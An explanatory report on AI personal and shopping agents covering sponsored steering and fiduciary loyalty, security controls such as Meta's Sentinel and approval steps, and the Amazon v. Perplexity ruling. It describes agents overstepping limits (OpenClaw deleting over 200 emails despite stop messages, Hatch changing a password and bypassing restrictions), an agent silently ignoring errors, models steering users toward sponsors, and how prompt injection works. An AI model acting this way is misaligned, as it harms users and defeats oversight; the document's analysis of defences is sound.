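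Most models recommended fewer sponsored flights when told to consider only the customer's interests, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended more. The newest models tested are about a year old. The researchers wrote the sponsorship instructions themselves, so the results show what could happen if a provider gave such instructions but aren't evidence that any provider has done so.

People are easy to influence in this way too. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book, after secretly marking a fifth of the books as sponsored. Of those using an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of those using a chatbot instructed to promote them. When the chatbot was also instructed to hide its intentions, the figure was 40.7%, and only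 about 15% of people reported noticing any bias.

### Where steering can enter

*Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) uses the term "shadow principals" for the developers, platforms and advertisers whose aims an agent may serve alongside its user's. The table separates what is documented from what critics fear.

| Route | In the hotel example | Documented | Only feared |
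|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Hotel A is at the top of the agent's list | Position affects agents' choices, and platforms sell high positions | A provider secretly orders the list by commission |
| Default choices | The agent adds breakfast or uses the provider's own payment service unless told otherwise | Gemini has paid through Google Pay | Defaults cost users money and earn the provider more |
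| Paid placement | A pays to be among the suggestions | OpenAI has tested labelled adverts in ChatGPT, and models favour sponsors in experiments | Payment influences an agent's choices without a label |
| Partnerships | A agrees to pay a fee for each booking | Meta plans to charge businesses for sales through Muse | The agent ignores hotels that have no agreement |
| Training | The provider rewards the model in training for bookings that earn commission | No public example | The model favours A without any instruction to do so |
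| Willingness to pay | The agent knows the user paid $240 last time and skips cheaper rooms | Models in experiments treat richer and poorer customers differently | A live agent uses a person's emails or bank records this way |

Users' willingness to pay is a central concern in *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, a June 2026 Open Markets Institute report by Sally Hubbard. Some sellers already adjust prices to what they know about each customer. Hubbard warns that an agent may know more than the seller about what its user would pay for, say, an airline ticket. The agent's provider could profit by letting the user pay more and taking a cut.

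An agent can steer users without its provider intending it. ProMarket describes an experiment in which people who took shopping advice from conversational AI tended to spend more without getting better products. A provider that charges a percentage of each sale would earn more from such a flaw and so have less reason to fix it.

### What the law asks of human agents

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) quotes the common-law definition of agency, which covers anyone who agrees to act on another person's behalf and under that person's control, and who has the power to affect that person's legal position. A broker who buys shares for a client is an example.

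Such a representative is usually a fiduciary, someone who must put the client's interests first. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) divides a fiduciary's obligations into duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour. Loyalty means not placing the client's interests below one's own or a third party's, and it is the duty at issue when an agent books hotel A for the commission. Professions enforce loyalty by banning self-dealing, restricting work under a conflict of interest and requiring members to disclose conflicts. Care means using competent, informed judgment, so an agent that books the wrong night has a problem with care.

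In *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, Owens and Law (2026) say that an estate agent, for example, cannot represent both a seller who wants the highest price and a buyer who wants the lowest. This is too strong, because many US states allow it if both sides consent. As this exception shows, an agent's duty to a client often allows a conflict of interest that the client knows about and agrees to.

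A representative can also breach the duty when the client loses nothing, as a lawyer does by trading shares on a client's confidential information. By that standard, secretly taking $20 to choose between two equal hotels would be wrong even before B cut its price.

Human advisers have this problem too. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, cite research in which insurance agents on commission recommended products that were strictly worse for their customers. The duty of loyalty exists because commissions tempt people, but it doesn't remove the temptation.

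### Who would owe the duty?

The software itself can't sensibly owe anything, because it is not a legal person and has no money to pay damages. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, a brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, would therefore place the duty on the company that trains the model and the company that offers the agent. They doubt that courts would do this under existing agency law, since users don't directly control what those companies do. They want Congress to create the duty, with four obligations:

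- Companies would disclose referral fees and other commercial ties that could influence the agent.
- They would not steer users towards their own or their partners' products in ways that materially harm the users' interests.
- They would need informed consent to use data from an errand for anything except carrying out the user's instructions.
- In sensitive areas such as finance, the agent would need the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions.

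Muse would probably have to change under the rule on data, because Meta can train on users' interactions unless they opt out. Amazon might also have to change its Alexa for Shopping agent because, according to Genasci Smith and colleagues, the company doesn't tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's products against alternatives.

The proposed duty would cover only the task the user delegated, and it would start in regulated sectors such as healthcare and finance. The brief's example of disloyalty, an agent that books an expensive affiliated hotel, might therefore not be covered at first. It also seems harsh to hold a company that only supplies the model responsible for a commission it knows nothing about, when the company that receives the commission is a more obvious choice.

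In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks ties a company's fiduciary duty to what it offers. A company that markets a system as a personal financial adviser would have stronger obligations than one whose users merely imagine the system has that role. This matters because, as Cheong, Hua and colleagues observe, people assume an agent will act in their interest. Hubbard would apply fiduciary duties wherever an agent does a human agent's job. If policymakers won't make agents work for users, Hubbard wants them at least to ensure that users know when an agent is working for a corporation.

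The CMA has more confidence in existing law. *Agentic AI and consumers* argues that steering which harms consumers' economic interests is probably already unlawful in the UK, whether a person or an AI does it. The CMA wants providers to train agents to disclose incentives and to keep audit logs, but opposes sweeping regulation. A test based on harm would cover the user who overpaid by $15. It fits the case of two equally priced hotels less well, because the commission was secret but cost the user nothing.

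Besides raising concerns about loyalty, the CMA warns that agents could discriminate between consumers, make people too reliant to notice mistakes, weaken price competition when sellers' systems react to one another, and lock users into one company's products. Personalisation could also make steering harder to see, because if every traveller gets a different offer, they learn very little by comparing offers with a friend.

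### Could users have agents of their own?

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) argue for "agent advocates", which users control and which act only for those users, instead of "platform agents", which companies run for their own benefit. They compare an advocate to a lawyer, who represents one side. Today's platforms are more like matchmakers that take a cut and set the rules under which the two sides can meet.

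Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents to win by default, because large companies already have the users, the data and the money to buy or undercut rivals. Today, a traveller can look up a hotel independently and ring it directly. People who leave such checks to a platform's agent will get less practice at them, which gives the platform more control over what they buy.

Proposals to help agents that advocate for users compete include publicly available models and computing power, shared technical standards, and rules that stop platforms from blocking agents. These advocates could carry credentials certifying their duty to the user, and independent clearinghouses could monitor transactions for fraud and collusion.

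They concede that a company selling advocates would face the same temptations as any other, and that nobody yet knows how to make an agent reliably loyal. Funding is another obstacle, because an advocate that takes no commission needs subscriptions or public money. It would still depend on platforms for information, and even a perfectly loyal agent can choose badly from a list if the platform sells its top places. But user control would remove the provider's commission from the hotel example, which no disclosure rule does.

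### How would anyone detect a breach?

Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that private lawsuits would be enough to enforce a duty of loyalty, because a traveller who overpays by $15 probably won't notice the loss and won't sue over it. Across a million bookings, those losses would total $15 million.

Sales figures don't reveal the problem either, because a persuasive bad recommendation can raise bookings as much as a good one. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) proposes a paired test. The same simulated traveller considers the same trip twice, once with a message from a model told about the commission and once with a plain factual description. Any difference in how often travellers accept must come from the message. With one model playing the travellers, the commission-aware model's message raised acceptance by 7.7 percentage points, or 11 extra bookings in 143 pairs. With another, it raised acceptance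 by 3.5 points.

These figures are weak evidence of how often steering happens in practice, because Liu used small models and picked cases where the decision was close. The method is more useful, because an auditor could send the Lisbon request with A's commission switched on and then off, and check whether the agent's choice changed. This test would require the provider's cooperation, and it would miss a preference learned in training, since the model would favour A both times.

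Auditors can also check an agent's logs. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) turns five duties from agency law into events that a program can look for in those logs, such as revealing the user's spending limit to the other side. Its loyalty test checks whether the agent ever accepts terms worse than that limit. An agent that paid $200 for hotel A would pass, because the limit was $220. To detect the disloyalty, an auditor would also need to know that the agent had seen B at $185 and that A was paying the provider.

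### Reputation, free access and disclosure

Providers have a good reason to be loyal if disloyalty drives users away. The CMA calls trust "a competitive asset", and Altman made the same point in his comment about hotels. But reputation deters disloyalty only if users notice it. If losing a user costs the provider $300, steering a booking to earn an extra $20 is profitable unless it has more than about a 7% chance of driving the user away (20 ÷ 300). If 15% of users noticed, as in the experiment with the secretive chatbot, steering would still be profitable unless nearly half of those who noticed left. A leaked company policy would do far more damage, so reputation probably deters an explicit plan to cheat users better than it deters a slight bias.

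Competition can also limit commissions. Tyler Cowen, who interviewed Altman, suggested that people might find a hotel with a clever agent and then book it through a cheap one. This would keep fees down, but an agent could still favour whoever paid them.

Commissions can benefit users by paying for agents they would otherwise have to do without. Users may still bear some of the cost, since a hotel that wants to keep $200 after a 10% commission has to charge about $222. A provider can fund free access by charging every hotel the same fee, so the need for money justifies commissions in general much better than it justifies secret or unequal ones.

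The evidence that disclosure works is poor, though it seems the simplest remedy. When Salvi and colleagues warned people about the promotion and labelled the sponsored books, 55.5% still chose one, not significantly fewer than without the warning. Greubel and colleagues had a chatbot advise investors on two funds, one of which left them with more money whichever way the market moved. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share of people who chose the better one fell by 29 percentage points. Telling investors that the chatbot came from a bank with a stake in their choice didn't weaken its influence.

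Showing people the alternatives seems to work much better. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the flight experiment but had the user ask for a neutral comparison table before the recommendation. Across ten open models, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0%. An approval step could include such a table, showing hotel A at $200, hotel B at $185 and the commission on each. The agent would still decide which hotels to list, and the table wouldn't help users who had let the agent book without asking.

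## What can go wrong when an agent holds a user's accounts, and what prevents it?

An agent with access to a user's accounts can make a mistake, do something the user never authorised, or follow instructions that an outsider has planted. All three have happened. Agent providers limit the damage mainly with controls outside the AI model, such as isolated computers, narrow permissions and approval steps, because nobody yet knows how to make the model fully reliable.

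### Error, overreach and deception

An agent errs when it carries out a request incorrectly, for example by ordering a kettle with the wrong plug. It oversteps when it does more than the user wanted, for example by cancelling a subscription when the user only asked what it cost. An outsider can also deceive the agent into acting against its user.

A Meta employee experienced the first kind in November 2026. Muse had been sending him weather and tide information for fishing when it added the balances of two bank accounts. He had never discussed banking with Muse and feared that it was sending him someone else's data, according to Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026). Colleagues received messages about orders they had not placed and a childcare request they had not made. Ma (2026), in *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's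 own employees*, reports that the model had made these messages up (hallucinated them) rather than leaked real data. A member of Meta's AI team blamed built-in prompts meant to engage users between sessions.

The best-known case of overreach happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, head of safety at Meta's AI division. Yue was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on her own computer and had told it to confirm with her before acting. After weeks of successful tests on a smaller inbox, she used it on her real one, and it deleted more than 200 emails. According to FAUN.dev, she messaged it several times from her phone telling it to stop, but it continued until she ran to the computer and shut it down. Axios says the agent deleted files on Yue's Mac, but FAUN.dev and The Decoder say it deleted emails.

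A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and Yue's real inbox exceeded the limit. OpenClaw compressed the earlier messages to make room, and her instruction to ask first was lost. Weeks of testing on a smaller inbox could not have revealed the problem, because that inbox never reached the limit. When Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it." This reply is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model can write a plausible explanation without any record of why it acted.

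Yue's rule was only a sentence in a conversation, and the agent lost it. That wouldn't have mattered if her email service had required a separate confirmation for every mass deletion.

In a similar incident a few weeks later, a Meta engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent took action without approval. Mann reports in *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* that this exposed sensitive company and user data to employees who had no right to see it. Meta confirmed the incident but said no user data was mishandled.

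Techdirt's *Meta Admits Its ‘AI' Helped Hackers Compromise 20,000 Instagram Accounts* (2026) describes how attackers got into other people's accounts largely by asking Meta's AI support assistant for access. That assistant worked for the platform, but a user's agent could be deceived in a similar way, since it also has power over accounts and reads messages from strangers.

Errors, overreach and deception need different remedies. Better models should make fewer errors, but preventing overreach requires limits that hold even when the model fails to apply them. Deception is the hardest to prevent because attackers can change their approach whenever a defence starts to work.

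### Where the reports about Muse come from

Many articles describe faults that Meta's staff found in Muse. The main ones lead back to three sets of leaks.

The Information published *Inside Meta's Efforts to Ensure Its Upcoming ‘Hatch' AI Agent Won't Go Rogue* shortly before Meta launched Muse, which was then called Hatch internally. According to the summary in Shopifreaks' *Meta's internal testing of its unreleased Hatch AI agent* (2026), Hatch changed the password on one employee's health-tracking account and sent an email it had been told to get approved first. It moved another tester's Chase Travel points into a Hyatt account instead of booking a hotel. It also steered someone to a scam site. A person familiar with the work said all of this happened before Meta added the current safety layer.

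That reassurance doesn't extend to the second set, which Katie Paul of Reuters published on launch day, 8 September. Her report draws on internal posts, some from that week. One tester had asked about the toys visible in pictures of a child's birthday party, and the agent got around its restrictions and exposed personal iCloud photos. Another had asked it to watch for tickets that sell out quickly. The agent stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes and ignored other errors without telling the user. This fault is less frightening, but it could easily make someone miss out on a seat.

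The invented bank balances belong to the third set, which Reuters reported on 18 November. Ma's article three days later repeats those posts and adds Meta's response, so it doesn't independently confirm that the posts are accurate.

Internal posts show what alarmed people but don't establish how often it happened. Meta also says that employees use different versions of Muse from the public. Some testers were delighted, including one who found the agent so useful in organising a three-week honeymoon in Indonesia that it became "the third participant". But Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, told Reuters that the company had delayed an April release to make Muse more secure, and that the extra work had brought it up to "the minimum bar" for release.

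### How prompt injection works

Prompt injection is text in a page, message or file that an agent mistakes for an instruction from its user. It is possible because the provider's rules, the user's request and the contents of a web page all reach the language model in one stream of text. Labels can mark where the page begins and ends, but the model has to learn to respect them, and it sometimes fails to do so.

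Older software had a related problem. A customer could type a database command into a form that asked for a name, and a badly written website would run it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the customer's data to the database separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. Language models have no equally reliable way to separate instructions from data. An agent also has to act on some of what a page says, such as that a kettle is out of stock or that a form needs a postcode.

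Suppose a user asks an agent to compare kettles, and one product review contains a passage that looks like a request from the user to forward some private information. A person would see that a stranger wrote it. The agent may see this too, but if it doesn't, it could use its access to the user's mailbox to carry out the request. Unlike sales copy that sways the agent's choice of kettle, the injected text can give the agent an unrelated task.

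Moxie Marlinspike, the software engineer who created the messaging service Signal, tested Hatch before its launch and got it to reveal a password just by emailing an account it could access, Shopifreaks reports. Anyone who knows an email address can send text to the agent that reads that mailbox.

Meta has proposed a rule of thumb for developers, the "Agents Rule of Two". It applies until researchers find a way to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably. Under this rule, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these three abilities in a session:

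- It reads content that an outsider could have written.
- It can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or send information out.

An agent that summarises a mailbox but can't send anything is exposed to text from outsiders and has access to private data. An injected message could make its summary misleading, but couldn't make it email the user's bank statements to a stranger. An agent that books travel from a fixed list of trusted suppliers has access to private data and can act on the user's behalf, but outsiders have much less opportunity to insert text into what it reads.

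A shopping agent on the open web usually needs all three, since it reads strangers' listings, knows the user's address and places orders. The rule then requires supervision, for example by a person who approves actions, and much of the protection depends on how carefully that person reads what they are approving.

### Why a low success rate can still be too high

When AI laboratories release a model, they often publish a system card, a document that describes how the model was tested. If the card includes an injection success rate, the test conditions matter as much as the number. A model will do better against a fixed list of old attacks than against an attacker who keeps adjusting them. The rate also depends on whether the provider's other safeguards were on, how many tries the attacker had, and whether an attack counted as a success when it put a wrong sentence in a reply or only when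 it caused an email to be sent.

Meta concedes in its safety report that Muse Spark, the model that powers Muse, is susceptible to prompt injection when it works as an agent, "like many peer models". Meta wrote the report for the model's release in its Meta AI assistant, so the finding covers the model on its own rather than Muse with all its safeguards.

Even a very low rate becomes a problem when attackers can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

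1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The rates in the table are invented to show how quickly the risk grows.

| Success rate per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts | After 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Sending a thousand emails costs an attacker almost nothing. If each email has a 1% chance of success, sending all of them to one person would almost certainly work at least once. Even at 0.01%, it would work about one time in ten. An attacker who doesn't care who the victim is can instead try many agents once each. If a million agents read the same page and 0.1% of them follow the text injected into it, about 1,000 users are affected.

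Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that ignores a message once will probably ignore an identical copy. Repeating the same message therefore succeeds less often than the formula predicts. An attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than one who only repeats the message.

A second safeguard can reduce the rate a lot. If 1% of attempts get past the model and an approval step stops 95% of those, only 0.05% succeed, or one in 2,000. But this again assumes that the two safeguards fail independently. A message that fools the model because it resembles a genuine request may also fool a hurried user, in which case the approval step adds very little protection.

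### A safeguard for each risk

Providers therefore combine several safeguards. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, sorts current practices into those that apply to the model, the guardrails and architecture around it, the harness (the software that runs the agent's loop) and the tools the agent can use. The table covers each of the main risks to a user.

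| Risk | Safeguard | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One user's agent reaches another user's data | An isolated computer for each user | The isolation software has a flaw |
| The agent changes something it was only supposed to look at | Separate permissions for reading and writing | It misunderstands or reveals what it reads |
| The agent keeps access it no longer needs | Limits by task and time | Harm can occur during the task |
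| The agent leaks a password or card number | Credentials that it can use but not see | It misuses an account it is signed in to |
| The agent spends too much | A spending cap | It buys the wrong thing for less than the cap |
| The user doesn't know what the agent did | An activity log | The user finds out too late |
| The agent does something hard to reverse | An approval step | The user approves without reading |

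Separate read and write permissions would have made a big difference to Yue. An agent that can only read an inbox can suggest 200 emails to delete, and a person can review the list. For some accounts, write permission should be divided further, because saving a draft is much less risky than sending it.

Hiding credentials from an agent addresses the weakness that Marlinspike found, since the agent can't reveal a password it has never seen. But hiding credentials wouldn't necessarily have stopped Hatch from changing the password on the health-tracking account, because an agent that is already signed in may be able to open the settings page. Password changes therefore need their own restriction, and Dots leave those changes to their users.

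A spending cap protects users only from the kinds of loss it counts. Gemini's hard cap limits payments, but the tester whose Chase points ended up at Hyatt lost flexibility in how to use them without spending any money. Muse's single-use virtual cards are more precise than a cap because they work only for the approved purchase.

Meta says Muse shows a complete audit trail of what it has done and what it plans to do. Users can trace a mistake through the past actions, and might prevent one by reviewing the plans. But few people are likely to check either while an agent works overnight, so the log is most useful after something has visibly gone wrong.

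Microsoft faced the same trade-offs with an agent that looks after cloud systems. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, Jaloza (2026) explains that human review made the agent safer but less autonomous, while permanent login credentials kept it autonomous but increased the risk. Microsoft compromised by moving control out of the model and into the software around it.

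### Labelling what the agent has read

Fixed permissions don't take into account what led an agent to act. A user may be happy for an agent to send emails, but not to send one because of a passage in a stranger's product review. Microsoft describes a method called information flow control, which tracks the source of an agent's information in three stages.

In one safeguard, software labels each piece of data the agent takes in to record whether it is trusted and who may read it. Anything derived from that data carries the restrictions of all its sources. For example, if Alice and Bob may read one document, and Bob and Charlie may read another, only Bob may read a summary of both. If either document is untrusted, so is the summary. Before each action, a program checks the labels and allows the action, blocks it or asks a person.

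In the kettle example, the review is untrusted and the user's bank statement is private. If the agent reads both and then tries to email a stranger, the program can detect that the action draws on both untrusted text and private data, and stop it. Its advantage over a filter that looks for suspicious wording is that it doesn't have to recognise the injected text as an attack.

The method's main drawback for shopping is its caution. Almost everything an agent learns from the open web is untrusted, so almost every later step would be labelled untrusted too. A strict system would therefore ask the user about many harmless actions, and relaxing it would let more attacks through.

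### How Sentinel works

Muse's main control is Sentinel, a program that checks the agent's outgoing traffic. Meta's engineers assumed from the start that Muse would make mistakes and might be under attack at any moment. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes two separate areas on each user's virtual machine.

Muse works in the first area, an isolated cell that contains its harness, the user's working files and the tools it runs. It handles web pages and other untrusted data there. The second area holds the security programs and more sensitive data. Administrator rights inside the cell don't extend to the whole machine. A safety program in the second area uses its own models and classifiers to check the inputs and outputs of Muse's main model for signs of prompt injection.

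Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, can propose an action but can't override Sentinel. Sentinel looks for an existing policy that permits the action and asks the user if it finds none, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its 'secure by design' personal AI agent Muse* (2026). Axios reports that Sentinel can also block an action outright.

Suppose a user has given Muse read access to a mailbox and asked it to find out whether a broken kettle is still under warranty. Sentinel allows Muse to search the mailbox for the receipt because reading is permitted. Muse then drafts a message to the shop. The user has not given Muse permission to send it, so Sentinel refers the draft to the user, who approves it. If the user has forbidden all access to a bank account, Sentinel blocks any attempt to open it.

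The approval request goes to the user without passing through the model. Otherwise, injected text might lead the model to describe a dangerous action as routine. Sentinel's rules also stay in force when the model compresses its memory, unlike Yue's instruction to OpenClaw.

Sentinel mostly checks whether an action is permitted, though, and many bad actions are. If a user lets Muse negotiate the sale of a car by email, Sentinel may not distinguish an unwise offer from a good one. The invented bank balances also went only to the user, and Muse doesn't need special permission to tell its user something. Broad permissions weaken the protection further, because "Muse may send email" lets an attacker do far more than "Muse may reply to this shop about this kettle until Friday".

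### Approval fatigue

A user who sees too many approval requests may start agreeing to all of them without reading. Meta executives told Axios they had this risk in mind, so Muse asks about sensitive actions but goes ahead with lower-risk tasks the user has already authorised.

CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without close review. They evidently checked the finished product more closely than the steps that produced it. A shopper might likewise examine the kettle in the basket but approve a request to share their contacts without reading it closely.

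The survey is only a rough guide to consumer agents. It relies on what programmers said about themselves, and they know more than most shoppers about what an agent's actions can do. Shoppers may read more carefully because their own money is at stake, or less carefully because they gave the agent the task to save effort.

A fingerprint or face check doesn't solve this. It proves that the right person approved the payment, but that person can approve it without looking at the total.

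### Every click, or only payments and messages?

Asking a user for approval more often can make them less safe. Suppose an agent runs ten errands a week, each with 20 actions, one of which is a payment or message. The user would get 200 requests a week if they had to approve every action, but only ten if they approved just the payments and messages.

Suppose also that the user will read at most 20 requests a week closely and approve the rest without doing so, and that close reading catches 90% of harmful actions. Over several months, the agent attempts ten harmful actions. Eight are payments or messages, and two are other actions, such as deleting files or changing a password.

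With approval of every click, the user reads one request in ten, so the expected number of harmful actions caught is:

10 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9

With approval of payments and messages only, the user reads every request but never sees the two other harmful actions:

8 × 1 × 0.9 = 7.2

The third column adds approval of deletions and account changes, assuming that these come up twice a week.

| | Every click | Payments and messages | Payments, messages, deletions and account changes |
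|---|---|---|---|
| Requests a week | 200 | 10 | 12 |
| Requests the user reads closely | 20 | 10 | 12 |
| Harmful actions caught, out of ten | 0.9 | 7.2 | 9.0 |
| Weekly reading time at 20 seconds each | About 7 minutes | About 3 minutes | 4 minutes |

The user who approves every click spends twice as long reading and catches far fewer harmful actions. To catch 7.2 of them, that user would have to read 80% of the requests, or 160 a week, which would take about 53 minutes. Shopping in person would probably be easier than reviewing that many requests.

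All the numbers are assumptions, and the comparison somewhat understates how well frequent approval works. Most people would look harder at a payment than at a cookie banner, so the first user would probably catch more than 0.9. But a request to approve a single click often gives the user very little information, while a request to approve a payment shows the product, the shop and the total.

Which actions need approval matters more than how many do. Requiring approval for payments and messages makes sense because they are hard to undo, but a rule limited to card payments and messages would have missed the password change and the transfer of loyalty points that were among the faults in Hatch. A well-designed rule would cover any action that is hard to reverse or gives someone else access to private information.

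### What remains exposed

The software that isolates an agent can have flaws. In the weeks before Muse's launch, Meta's engineers found several vulnerabilities in the virtual machines. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) reports that at least one could have let an ordinary user break out of a virtual machine and reach sensitive internal Meta databases. Several teams worked nights and weekends to fix them. The push began on 27 August and lasted "a handful of weeks", so some of the work probably continued after the launch on 8 September.

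Koebler notes that such a push isn't unusual before a major release. But an anonymous source at Meta said that the company had rushed out "half-baked protections" and that many senior engineers considered a massive data breach inevitable. This is one insider's account of colleagues' opinions. Meta says it is proud of its work to make Muse safe.

Permissions can also fail when users don't realise what they have granted. Muse reminded one Meta employee to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. She said she hadn't given Muse access to other apps, but a colleague found that it had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones. Meta disputes this and says that Android users must opt in, according to Ma. Muse could have read the message without breaking Signal's encryption, because a phone decrypts a message before showing it in a notification.

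Muse can also work on a user's Mac, where it needs permission to control the computer and record the screen. Meta requires users to confirm this twice. Once they do, separate permissions for email and calendar offer less protection, because Muse can see whatever the user opens.

The provider can also access users' virtual machines. According to SiliconANGLE, David Singleton, a vice president of engineering at Meta, acknowledged that only policy stops the company from looking inside them. The planned confidential version would prevent this, but it wouldn't help with errors or prompt injection, because the agent would still need to read the data and act on it.

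Users can tell Meta's AI agent Muse to forget something, but their friends and relatives have no such control over what it has learned about them (Krištopaitytė, 2026, *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*).

### Who has tested these agents from outside?

Marlinspike was one of the few named outsiders to test Muse before its launch. Meta also ran a private bug bounty, which pays researchers who report flaws, and opened it to everyone on launch day. It offers up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects a single user, and up to $300,000 for an escape from the virtual machine. Payments this large give researchers a good reason to report a flaw instead of selling it.

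Through the bounty, an outside researcher soon reported a flaw that could have let an attacker into a user's virtual machine, and Meta responded by making a safety warning in Muse clearer, according to Reuters' *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026). A few days earlier, Fadilpašić's *Meta Muse already has a majorly worrying zero-day security issue* (2026) had described a flaw that Meta knew about but had not yet patched. The two flaws were probably different, because Reuters described the one it covered as previously undisclosed.

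Some outside tests concern the underlying models instead. Fortune (2026) reports that the testing company Irregular accidentally gave one of Meta's models internet access during a cybersecurity test, and the model exploited a security vulnerability. The incident shows how isolation can fail through human error, but the model was not running as Muse or subject to Sentinel's restrictions.

A bounty also can't measure how likely users are to suffer an attack. It pays for individual flaws, so ten reports in a month could mean that an agent has many flaws or that many skilled people are looking for them. To compare Muse, Dots and Gemini, an independent tester would have to run the same attacks against all three with their normal safeguards on, let the attackers adapt, and count how often real harm followed. The tester would also have to repeat the tests regularly, because an update to the model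 or to a program like Sentinel can change the results.

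## May a website turn away an agent that its own customer sent?

US websites can generally try to block AI agents and can forbid customers to use them. But in August 2026 a federal appeals court held that Amazon probably couldn't use the main US anti-hacking law against Perplexity, whose shopping agent works through the customer's own browser. The court didn't decide how that law applies to agents that run on their provider's computers, such as Muse, which Amazon blocked in September.

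### Amazon sues Perplexity

Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told it that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use the Amazon store. Browsers normally identify themselves to websites with a line of text called a user-agent string. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognise Comet's agent, the Assistant. Amazon detected and blocked the Assistant anyway, but only at first. It also sent Perplexity a letter demanding that it stop.

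In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the US federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law. The CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, but it also lets victims sue. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its servers without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 in damage. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a rival product that undermined Amazon's advertising and upselling.

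On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both laws and granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that a court can make before trial if the claimant seems likely to win. She ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems, stop creating or using Amazon accounts for them, and destroy the Amazon data the agents had collected.

Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. Power's website gathered people's social media accounts in one place, and its users gave it access to their Facebook accounts. Facebook told Power to stop, but Power continued. The court held that Power needed permission both from the users, who controlled their own pages, and from Facebook, which stored the data on its servers. By the same reasoning,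 a customer's permission wasn't enough for Perplexity once Amazon had refused.

Perplexity appealed, and the Ninth Circuit suspended the injunction while it considered the case. The order never took effect (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, *Who's Really at the Keyboard?*, 2026). Outside supporters of Perplexity's appeal included Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and civil liberties groups, which filed the *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (ACLU, 2026). Amazon called Comet "a textbook violation" of the law, according to *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Law360, 2026). At the hearing on 11 June, one judge worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the injunction under such an old statute (Riley, *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI*, 2026).

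### Why the appeals court sided with Perplexity

On 4 August three Ninth Circuit judges cancelled the injunction because they thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all.

The judges began with the fact that only the customer's browser contacts Amazon, not Perplexity's servers. They then considered whether Perplexity had used the Assistant to get in. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court read "whoever" as a person, which in law can include a company. In the main passages, quoted in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit*, the court said that however advanced the Assistant is, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and that the customer is the one who uses it to access Amazon. Perplexity's servers guide the Assistant, but the court held that this alone doesn't amount to entering Amazon's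 servers.

The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts interpret unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour. Amazon's lawsuit was civil, but the same words of the CFAA define the crime, so a broad reading would apply to prosecutions too. If Perplexity violated the Act, a customer who asked Comet to buy a kettle could be guilty of helping it. The court thought Congress was unlikely to have intended that.

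Because the court found no access by Perplexity, it did not have to decide whether Perplexity had authorisation, and so it avoided applying *Power Ventures*. The judges in that case had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers and spent most of their analysis on whether it had permission. The new ruling doesn't overturn that analysis, but a platform now has to prove access first.

Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, describes a comparison that Perplexity offered the court. When someone shops on Amazon with Apple's Safari browser, Safari may fill in the address and payment details, but nobody would say that Apple has accessed Amazon's site. Perplexity's Assistant does more than Safari, since it can also choose the product. That difference matters a great deal for loyalty but less for the CFAA, where the issue is who accesses the computer.

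The California claim failed for the same reason. This part of the ruling seems less secure, because the state law also covers a person who causes access. The customer starts the task, but Perplexity's instructions help cause each click.

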